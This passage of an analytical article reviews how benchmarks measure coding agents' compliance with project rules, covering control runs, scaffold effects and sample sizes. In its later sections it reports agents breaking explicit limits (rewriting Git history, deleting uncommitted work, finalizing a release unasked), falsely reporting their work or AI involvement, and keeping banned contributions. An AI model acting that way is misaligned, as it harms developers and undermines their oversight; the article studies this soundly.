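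*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on issues from open-source repositories that have rules for AI contributions. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 ran at least one of the project's required checks in 23 of 25 runs, both with and without the rule copied into `AGENTS.md`. The agent was already in the habit of running checks, so a benchmark that always stated the rule would have reported 92% compliance even though stating it made no visible difference. The same agent disclosed AI assistance in 40% of runs without the disclosure rule in `AGENTS.md` and in 76% with it.

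The runs without the quoted rule are imperfect controls, because the repository already contained the rule. But the four agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of these 347 runs. The comparison is less certain for disclosure of AI use, because the agents received the form that contributors fill in to describe their changes, and some projects may ask about AI there.

### Scoring only the rules that oppose a habit

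In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) used control runs to decide which rules to count. Their benchmark has 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules in places such as the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files and the user's messages. Twelve models did every task three times, and these runs produced verdicts on 256 different rules.

The researchers ran tasks without the rule on nine model versions to find out what models do by default. If at least five of the nine gave the same result, the researchers labelled the rule as matching the default, opposing it or neutral. They then calculated each model's accuracy on all rules and on only the opposing ones.

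The models scored between 72.1% and 85.9% across all rules, and between 66.1% and 78.6% on the opposing rules. Every model did worse on the opposing rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on both measures, but some models with adjacent ranks swapped places. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 79.0% to 71.9%, while GLM-5.1 fell only from 78.8% to 75.2%.

These gaps understate the difference between the two kinds of rule, because opposing rules make up 52% of the verdicts in the overall score. The average gap of 5.8 points means models followed opposing rules about 12 points less often than the other rules.

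The lower scores still partly reflect habit, because the labels describe what most of the nine versions did, and a particular model may behave differently. In the study of contribution rules, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex ran a required check unprompted in 4% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 92%, so a single label for "run the tests" would be wrong for one of them. Also, only 44% of the verdicts on opposing rules used labels from the control runs. Most of the other labels came from earlier curation, and Huang and colleagues could not trace the rest.

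The verdicts are not very reliable. GPT-5.2 helped judge about 87% of them, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62% of the 116 cases in which both reached a clear verdict (kappa 0.16). The finding that models do worse on opposing rules is more reliable than the size of the gap, because all 12 models also did worse on those rules in the verdicts decided by programs alone. The average gap there was 13.1 points, which is larger than the gap across all verdicts partly because opposing rules make up only a fifth of the program-only verdicts and so lower the overall score less.

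Comparisons between groups of rules can also mislead if they don't account for what models do by default. Models kept 54.5% of the rules in the user's messages, the lowest rate for any location, but all of the rules that the benchmark scored there went against that default, while the other locations had a mixture. The low rate therefore doesn't show on its own that agents neglect their users.

Researchers can also choose difficult rules without doing control runs. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that go against common training habits, such as writing code without comments. *ReFormBench* (2026), which tests the formatting of answers, comes closer to a control for each model. It starts with the model's own unrestricted answer and picks rules that answer doesn't already follow.

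A tester could do the same with coding agents by running each agent without rules and then imposing the ones it would have broken. The tester would also need a second set of runs without the rules as a control. Suppose an agent adds a package in half of its attempts at a task, and the tester selects the task because the agent added one the first time. On the next attempt, the agent has a 50% chance of complying even if the tester never states the rule. A tester who compared the new runs only with the first ones would wrongly attribute that change to the rule.

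### No file, a rules file and a neutral file

Testers often deliver rules in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`. The file also gives the agent more text to read, which may affect its work regardless of what the rules are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules raised Claude Code's success rate on a selected group of SWE-bench tasks by 13.8 points, the same gain as from rules chosen by experts. A tester who compared only the experts' file with no file would wrongly attribute the gain to the file's content.

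*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) therefore added a third condition, a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Four agents worked on small web services, and hidden tests checked the results. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
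| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI passed every test with the neutral file, so the content of the rules file, not just its presence, probably caused the drop to 67.7%. One rule required an idempotency key (a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request) for any operation that a client might retry, which conflicted with another rule to implement exactly what each task asks. In six of its 12 projects, Codex CLI required keys that the task had not mentioned. The hidden tests never send a key, so the server rejected their requests.

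Here the lower test score is evidence that a rule influenced the agent. The other three agents prioritized the task and lost less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI would probably rank first in a compliance check for the key rule, and would rank last in one for the rule about doing exactly what the task asks.

The smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret because each agent did each project only once per condition. Claude Code did worst with the neutral file, which contained no rules, so that drop may well be noise.

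Dhuri also tested whether agents would add a package. Each of five small projects contained a file that recommended an invented package for a job that Python's standard library can do. The rules file allowed only Flask, a web framework, and the standard library, and included an extra rule for this test. Three agents did each project once per condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent added the package |
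|---|---|
| No file | 0 of 15 |
| Rules file | 0 of 15 |
| Neutral file | 1 of 15 |

In the middle row, the agents never added the package, with or without the rule, so the rule had no violations to prevent. The runs with the rule would look like perfect obedience on their own. The rule may still be useful, because zero additions in 15 runs without it is compatible with a true rate as high as about 22%.

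A better test would use packages that agents often install. The tester could try candidate tasks without the rule, keep those in which agents add a package in about half of the runs, and then run those tasks again with and without the rule. If the rule raised compliance from 50% to 95%, 20 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### What following the rules costs

Control runs can also show whether rules make it harder to produce working code. Zhu and colleagues ran ANCHOR's tasks with and without their constraints, using seven models in each of two scaffolds, OpenCode and Cline. Adding the constraints raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Individual results ranged from a drop of 4.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Cline to a gain of 4.5 points for Qwen-3.5-Plus in OpenCode.

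The average could hide two opposite effects. Constraints can take effort away from the fix, but they can also contain hints about it.

Zhu and colleagues report compliance only for the runs with constraints. If they also applied the checklists to the runs without constraints, they could estimate how much of an agent's score comes from what it would do anyway. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passed 70.1% of the single-rule items, but nobody knows how many it would have passed without being given the rules. The researchers note that conservative behaviour is often enough to satisfy a prohibition.

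Dente and colleagues found a much larger drop in test performance in their *Constraint decay* study. The control version of their blogging-server task specifies a web framework but no other structural rule. Other versions add up to three rules, which require the four-layer architecture, a database, and an object-relational mapper (ORM). The ORM rule always comes with a database rule. There are ten versions for each of eight frameworks, including the control. The table shows the average share of test assertions that some of the agents passed, counting any run that broke a rule as zero.

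| Model and scaffold | No added rules | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

The more capable combinations of model and scaffold lost about 30 points on average between the first column and the last. GPT-5.2 recovered 21 points when the prompt added the ORM. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming an ORM gave the model clearer guidance on how the server should access its data. GPT-5.2 did only four tasks at each level, so the recovery may depend on which tasks those were.

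The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in exactly one rule. This is more informative than the totals, because it shows which rules cause the loss:

| Added rule | Average change in assertions passed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points | 2.5 |
| SQLite | −14.3 points | 2.5 |
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 points | 1.6 |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | −1.5 points | 2.1 |
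| Sequelize (ORM for JavaScript) | −0.6 points | 2.2 |

The two ORM results are too small to distinguish from zero. They measure the added difficulty of using an ORM in a server that already needs a database, so they don't show that ORMs are easy to use.

### Limits on editing and demands that enlarge the job

The results, +0.7 and −30, most likely differ because the two studies used different kinds of rule. An agent with no database rule can keep users and articles in ordinary variables, but one that must use PostgreSQL also has to define tables, connect to the database and write correct queries. As the number of rules rose from zero to three, the average number of tokens the models read per run tripled, from 1.0 million to 3.1 million, and the number they wrote doubled.

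The failures fit this explanation. Dente and colleagues classified the failed runs of two models and found that about 71% were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved incorrectly. Faulty queries and misuse of the database or ORM were among the main causes. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1% of the failures were rule violations. The agents mostly tried to follow the rules but made mistakes in the additional code.

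Many of ANCHOR's rules limit how an agent may edit an existing project, and limits such as "at most 5 files" rarely hinder a normal fix. Others require extra work, such as a regression test or a detailed report, but this work doesn't change the fix itself, so it would rarely affect the results of the original tests.

Disobedience may also have reduced the difference between ANCHOR's runs with and without a rule, because an agent that ignores a rule works much as it would without one. Even the best agent failed about 30% of the single-rule items. In *Constraint decay*, by contrast, nearly all the servers that passed every test also passed the static verifiers.

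The studies also differ in their tasks and scoring. In one, agents fix existing repositories and are scored on completed tasks, while in the other they build new servers and are scored on assertions. Dente and colleagues also had agents restore missing features in existing servers. The agents often failed, but every version of these tasks included the structural rules, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed to the failures. A direct comparison would test both kinds of rule on the same tasks. For example, some prompts for the blogging server could limit the number of files and others could require PostgreSQL.

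A rule's wording doesn't show how much it changes the task. The header list for STLite Vector turns a short wrapper into about 130 lines of code with manual memory management, even though it is worded as a limit. Adding the list would probably lower test scores even if every agent obeyed it. Neither a drop in test scores nor a stable score therefore shows whether agents followed the rule.

### Repeated runs and small samples

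Agents don't behave the same way every time they attempt a task. *AgentLens* reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases, all with the same setup. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. If an agent passes a case half the time, one run with a rule and one without will give different results half the time, even if the rule has no effect.

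Averages vary less, but still enough to affect a comparison. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Most of the changes for individual agents in ANCHOR are no larger than that, and ANCHOR did not measure variation between repeated runs.

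ANCHOR's average across agents is more reliable. Treating the 14 combinations as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to +2.0 points for the +0.7-point average. The combinations share the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but not nearly large enough to make a loss close to 30 points plausible.

Small effects take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the benchmark and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. In the Harness-IF results, a model's accuracy on the same task varied by an average of 15.6 points across three rounds, more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst models overall.

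Testers need a variety of tasks as well as repeated runs, because repeating one task doesn't show whether a rule works in others. They should run the same tasks with and without the rule and compare the results task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

Very low counts should be read as cautiously as very high ones. In their study of contribution rules, Yang, He and Zhou tested Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on a repository that bans AI contributions. The agent declined to contribute in none of 30 runs without the ban quoted in `AGENTS.md`, and in three of 30 runs with it. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. The rule may have had a real effect, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

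### Differences between scaffolds

The scaffold can affect compliance more than many rules do. On ANCHOR's checklist, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of items in OpenCode but only 30.8% in Cline. Qwen-3.5-Flash did better in Cline, passing 48.4% of items there and 34.3% in OpenCode. Task completion rates may not reveal such differences. GPT-5.3-Codex completed almost the same share of tasks in both scaffolds, 37.4% and 37.7%, but passed 67.9% of items in OpenCode and 62.9% in Cline.

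A control run must use the same scaffold, version and settings as the run with the rule. Repeating the comparison in a second scaffold shows whether the effect is general. In *Constraint decay*, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored higher in Mini-SWE-Agent and GPT-5-mini scored higher in OpenHands, but both models' scores fell in both scaffolds as rules were added.

A scaffold can also spoil a control run by supplying the rule itself. If its built-in prompt discourages new packages, the agent gets that instruction even when the tester leaves it out. The tester may then mistake the scaffold's effect for the model's habit, and the behavior may disappear in another scaffold or after an update. Testers can check for this by recording everything the scaffold sends to the model, as OctoBench does, and searching it for instructions that resemble the rule.

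## Which rules agents break and what compliance scores add

Most benchmarks have no control runs, but their results still show which rules a user should expect an agent to break.

### Violations and rankings in ProjDevBench

Lu and colleagues reviewed the code and found agents that included prohibited standard headers, wrote `using namespace std` despite the ban, edited protected templates, left out required files, committed build files, gave the executable the wrong name or never pushed their work. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show which violations are common.

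Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 generally does better on the tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complies better with the specification. They ran both models in five scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Tests, GPT-5 | Tests, Sonnet 4.5 | Review, GPT-5 | Review, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | 72.1 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 86.3 |
| Codex CLI | 76.7 | 57.5 | 82.3 | 72.0 |
| Cursor | 69.3 | 68.4 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
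| GitHub Copilot | 58.6 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Claude Code | 50.7 | 63.8 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| Average | 65.5 | 63.6 | 79.2 | 82.9 |

In Augment, GPT-5 leads by 6 points on the tests and Sonnet 4.5 leads by 13 in the review, so the models rank differently on the two scores. In each of the other four scaffolds, the same model leads on both. The averages fit the researchers' conclusion, but the differences are small for a benchmark with 20 tasks and one run of each.

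Sonnet 4.5's lead in average review score comes entirely from the 15 tasks that start from a partial codebase, where it scores 85.4 and GPT-5 scores 78.8. On the five tasks without a codebase, GPT-5 leads by 80.2 to 75.2. All eight protected-file rules are in the tasks with a codebase, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at leaving supplied files alone. Its lead may also just reflect more readable code, since readability counts towards the review score.

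### Compliance by type of rule

ANCHOR has enough rules to compare types of rules. Zhu and colleagues calculated these rates for seven models, each in two scaffolds, and weighted every task equally within a category.

| Category | Rules kept | Tasks with such a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | 72.4% | 47 |
| Security | 68.7% | 48 |
| Scope of changes | 66.6% | 274 |
| Code style | 65.7% | 167 |
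| Implementation | 63.9% | 174 |
| Environment | 63.2% | 66 |
| Testing | 56.6% | 297 |
| Tool use | 55.7% | 234 |
| Workflow | 50.1% | 284 |
| Reporting | 41.0% | 162 |

The 72.4% for dependencies and build is based on only 49 rules. Running more models on the same rules would not make it much more reliable, because a few unusually easy or hard rules would affect every model. The margin of error could be as large as 13 points, which is enough to change the order of the top six categories but far too small to explain the gap between dependencies and reporting.

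Rules about libraries, files and language features mostly belong to categories in the upper half of the table. Many are prohibitions, which an agent can follow by working as usual. Rules in the bottom categories require extra steps, often at a particular moment, such as running a test before the first edit or listing every command at the end. An agent that works as usual is likely to break these rules.

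The true rate for reporting may be even lower than 41.0%, because ANCHOR's LLM judge tended to pass incomplete reports. The judge was also lenient about the order of steps. Even so, among the relations between rules, agents did worst on order, passing 46.7% of the THEN items compared with 58.1% of the AND items and 64.0% of the PRIORITY items.

MultiCodeIF, the benchmark in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), tests single answers in 14 programming languages. It has 1,526 tasks with one constraint each, in nine categories. Programs check most of the concrete rules, and GPT-4-Turbo judges the more abstract ones.

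| Category | Example | Average rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| Code context | Use the method in the supplied code | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | 58.8% | 75.4% |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 52.3% | 71.7% |
| Coding style | Use `snake_case` for variables | 51.8% | 58.8% |
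| Data structure | Use a binary search tree | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Interface | Return a list | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 33.0% | 67.0% |

The paper describes the averages as covering all six models it tested, but most of the averages match its detailed results only without DeepSeek-R1. Including that model changes each average by at most about 2.5 points.

The low average for code quality comes largely from two small models that scored 2% and 5%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, the hardest category was data structures, which is also the closest to ProjDevBench's container bans. However, the examples in this category mostly require a structure instead of forbidding one, and a model can't comply by accident when it has to use a binary search tree.

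Rules about libraries come first in both tables, and the leading models that Zhong and colleagues tested in SWE-IF also followed nearly all of them. That makes the ranking more believable than the exact figures, which depend on the checks and on how hard the rules are. For example, MultiCodeIF's environment category also includes rules about the programming language, and one of its tools, Guesslang, guesses the language from the code's text, so some of the 26% of failures in that category may be wrong guesses.

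### What developers complain about

Benchmark builders choose which rules to test, but in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at the rules developers set in their own work. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories and had GPT-5.4 search them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the log didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

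The most common problem was breaking an explicit constraint, which the agent did in 38.3% of the episodes. It misread the request in 27.0%, made false reports about its own work in 22.6% and wrote faulty code in 17.8%. (An episode can have more than one type of problem.) These are shares of complaints, not rates of rule-breaking, because nobody counted the rules that agents kept.

Many of the constraints concerned how the agent should work with the developer. Agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them. One agent turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. Developers notice such violations at once, but they can more easily miss an extra header in a long file. Because the data include only violations that someone mentioned, the study probably undercounts the ones that static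 checks find most easily.

Constraint violations made up 49.5% of the episodes in command-line tools and 32.3% in code editors. Tang and colleagues note that the two groups also used different agents for different work, so the interface may not be the cause of the difference.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of complaints per user message fell, while the share that involved a broken constraint rose. The larger share could mean that agents broke constraints more often, or that violations became rarer but faulty code declined even faster. The second explanation would fit models that developers train mainly to pass tests.

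Most episodes only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. In 11 of the 16,118 episodes, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, usually by crossing an explicit limit. In one case it finalized a release without confirmation, and in another it rewrote the Git history and deleted uncommitted work. These cases would barely change an average compliance rate, which is another reason to report compliance with essential rules separately.

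A compliance check shouldn't rely on the agent's final message. In about one in six of the constraint violations in the study, the agent also misreported its work, for example by saying a condition was met when the log showed it wasn't.

### Rules that agents never read

An agent may break a rule because it never read it, because it lost track of it while working, or because it put finishing the task first. The code can look the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

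The study of contribution rules by Yang, He and Zhou comes closest to separating these causes. Each run gave an agent one of 106 issues from 49 open-source projects, and the agent had to fix the problem and write a description of its changes. The project had a rule of one of four types. In the first condition, the rule stayed where the project keeps it, often in a file such as `CONTRIBUTING.md`. In the second, the researchers quoted it in `AGENTS.md`. In the third, they took runs from the first condition in which the agent had broken the rule, and sent one message that named the rule and asked the agent to correct its work. These are the totals for the four agents:

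| Rule | Complied, rule in the project's files | Complied, rule quoted in `AGENTS.md` | Corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 35 of 120 | 70 of 120 | 64 of 86 |
| Run the required checks | 49 of 102 | 48 of 103 | 58 of 62 |
| Do not contribute AI-generated work | 0 of 118 | 3 of 116 | 13 of 117 |
| Leave a certain step to a human | 0 of 37 | No estimate | 3 of 37 |

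For disclosure, not having read the rule was a large part of the problem. Quoting it doubled the number of runs that complied.

Yang, He and Zhou also report that in 242 of 248 violations (97.6%), the agent had never opened the policy. That share would be nearly as high if reading made no difference, because agents left the policy unopened in 96.5% of all 347 runs. Agents broke the rule in 6 of the 12 runs in which they opened the policy (50%) and in 242 of the 335 in which they didn't (72%). The difference is in the expected direction, but 12 runs are too few to estimate how much reading helps, so the experiment with the quoted rule is better evidence.

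Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and agents also ticked boxes stating that no AI had been involved. A text search for a disclosure would accept one that named the wrong model. The correction message worked in only 11 of 25 runs with GPT-5.3-Codex because the model often responded by adding a disclosure with the wrong name. Yang, He and Zhou suggest that the scaffold should fill in the model's name, since the name is available to it.

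### Rules that get lost during the work

The pattern was different for required checks. Quoting the rule in `AGENTS.md` had no visible effect, although the paper's abstract says that quotes help with verification. A single message sent after the agent finished its work fixed nearly every violation. GPT-5.3-Codex ran a required check in 2 of 26 runs with the rule quoted, and in all 27 runs in which it received the message. The agent was clearly able to run the checks, and the scaffold loads the file that contained the rule, so the most likely explanation is that the rule had too little influence by the time the agent decided it was done. However, the message also differed from the quote in that it concerned a single rule and told the agent that it had made a mistake.

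SWE-IF is a cleaner test of whether models follow a rule less reliably as a session goes on. In one version of the benchmark, the model first solves a task and then receives five instructions in separate turns, revising its code after each one. The order is random, so the first instruction is no harder on average than the last. On everyday programming tasks, the final code from all 31 models followed the last instruction more often than the first, by about four points on average. The early instructions were still in the model's context, so either the model attended to them less or its later edits undid work that had complied.

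The effect was much smaller in the strongest models. DeepSeek V3 kept the first instruction in 61.7% of tasks and the last in 75.6%, while GPT-5 kept them in 86.1% and 86.8%. Coding agents work for far more than five turns, though, so the result doesn't show that a strong model will still follow a rule after a hundred.

In the developers' sessions, Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, which probably underestimates how often agents lose track of rules. The label covers cases in which the agent visibly drops an earlier decision in the log, such as by going back to a design the developer had replaced. Among constraint violations, 73.7% were labeled "instruction-following failure", the category for cases where the agent had clearly received the instruction and no more specific cause fitted. Human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample.

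### Rules that get in the way of finishing

Bans on AI contributions produced the worst results, even after a message named the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which withdrew most often, did so in 7 of 30. Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist instructions to undo it.

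The results for bans don't necessarily mean that the agents valued the task above the rule. The user had asked for a fix, and nothing left the test environment, so an agent could reasonably have prepared the fix and let the user decide whether to submit it. The benchmark counts a finished set of changes with a description as a submission, and gives credit only if the agent says it is declining because of the policy. A fairer test of the ban would count work as submitted only if the agent sent it to the project.

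That objection is weaker for the rule about leaving a step to a human, because the agent often carried out the step the project had reserved. But each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to sort failures by cause. In ANCHOR, the rules are in the request itself, so the agent always receives them. A language model labelled 20,726 failures in the runs of the 14 main combinations:

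| Label | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did not notice the rule | 38.2% |
| It gave the rule low priority | 21.9% |
| It complied only in part | 14.5% |
| It misunderstood the rule | 13.3% |
| The scaffold interfered | 6.9% |
| It lacked the ability | 5.2% |

The labelling model worked only from the text of the rule and the judge's reasons, with no access to what the agent had noticed. An agent that overlooks a rule behaves much like one that ignores it. The small share for lack of ability is more credible, because most of the rules ask for things these agents do routinely. Failures to run tests or follow a workflow mostly got the first label. Failures to keep changes within limits mostly got the second, which is at least plausible because going over a limit often makes a fix easier.

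A tester can separate the causes more reliably by changing the run. Suppose an agent edits the protected file `exceptions.hpp` in the STLite Vector task. The trajectory shows whether it opened the README that contains the rule. If it didn't, the tester can put the rule in the prompt and try again. If the agent still edits the file, the tester can repeat the rule when the agent says it has finished, and see whether it restores the file. An agent that restores the file and gets its code working without the edit had probably lost track of the rule. One that refuses may have put the task above the rule, or may have been unable to solve the task without the edit.

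### What compliance adds to test results

A separate compliance score may add little if agents that pass more tests also follow more rules. On ANCHOR, the two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between task completion and the share of checklist items passed across 19 combinations of model and scaffold (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). For the 16 combinations in ProjDevBench, the correlation between test and review scores works out at about 0.47. ProjDevBench has far fewer tasks, so random variation in the scores lowers its correlation, and the readability ratings may lower it further. ANCHOR includes some weak models that did badly at everything, which raises its correlation.

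Rankings compare agents, but users have to decide whether to accept a particular piece of work. They can learn very little from ANCHOR's tests about whether that work complies. Averaged over 18 combinations, agents passed every checklist item in 6.8% of the tasks they completed and 5.1% of those they didn't. Even when the tests pass, a user still has to assume that the agent broke something on the checklist.

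The developers' sessions seem to support this. Constraint violations and faulty code appeared in the same session only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that following constraints and writing correct code are distinct. But some of the effect may come from combining two kinds of session. Violations were more common in command-line tools and faulty code was more common in editors, so the two would appear together less often than chance predicts even if they were unrelated within each group.

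Zhong and colleagues asked whether compliance helps to predict which models people prefer. They took ratings from the coding section of LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings summarize more than 800,000 votes. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of the original tasks it solved and the share of tasks in which it followed one added VeriCode instruction. They then combined the two:

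```text
combined score = a × instruction score + (1 - a) × test score
```

They tried values of *a* between 0 and 1 and measured how closely the combined score matched the ratings. A mixture of instructions and tests always matched best. For everyday programming tasks, the best weight on instructions was 0.4 when comparing the scores themselves and 0.7 when comparing only the rankings. Instructions alone predicted the rankings better than tests alone on these tasks, but tests alone did better on contest problems.

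The best mixture could not have done worse than either score alone, because the values of *a* include 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues chose the weight and reported the result on the same models, so some of the improvement may come from fitting those models. Choosing the weight using half of the models and predicting the ratings of the other half would be more convincing.

The everyday tests also separate models less well than the contest tests. GPT-5 solved 46.5% of the everyday tasks and Mistral Medium 3 solved 45.4%, while their instruction scores were 82.9% and 73.6%. On the contest problems, they solved 71.5% and 40.7%. Instruction-following scores may therefore add most where the functional tests are weak, and better everyday tests might reduce their contribution.

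The people who voted never saw the VeriCode instructions. The result shows that models that follow rules about style, documentation and program structure also tend to be the ones people like, but general ability could explain both. Few of the instructions concerned libraries, and none protected a file, because the tasks ask for a single Python function. The study is good evidence that tests miss something people value in code, but it provides little evidence of how much following a header rule matters to the person who set it.

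### Newer models and FrontierCode

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The strongest model was Claude Opus 4.8 in ANCHOR and GPT-5.5 in the contribution-rules study. Better models may well follow more of the rules that add a step, since GPT-5.5 ran required checks unprompted far more often than GPT-5.3-Codex. However, GPT-5.5 was no better at withdrawing banned work.

The newest models do have scores on FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's changes. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. The criteria cover correctness, test quality, style, the project's standards and whether the agent kept its changes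 within scope. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that this version grades changes using hidden tests and a rubric written by the maintainers, which includes a clean build and the project's conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, again grading whether a maintainer would merge the agent's changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. This score can't serve as a compliance rate because a change can fall short through a bug, a poor test or an unrelated edit, and a single score doesn't show which. In version 1.1, the agent received a repository and one issue, so it had to infer at least some of the conventions from the code. Breaking an unstated convention is a failure of judgement more than of instruction-following. Results for each criterion,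 with a note on which requirements the agent had received in writing, would show how often the newest models break explicit rules.
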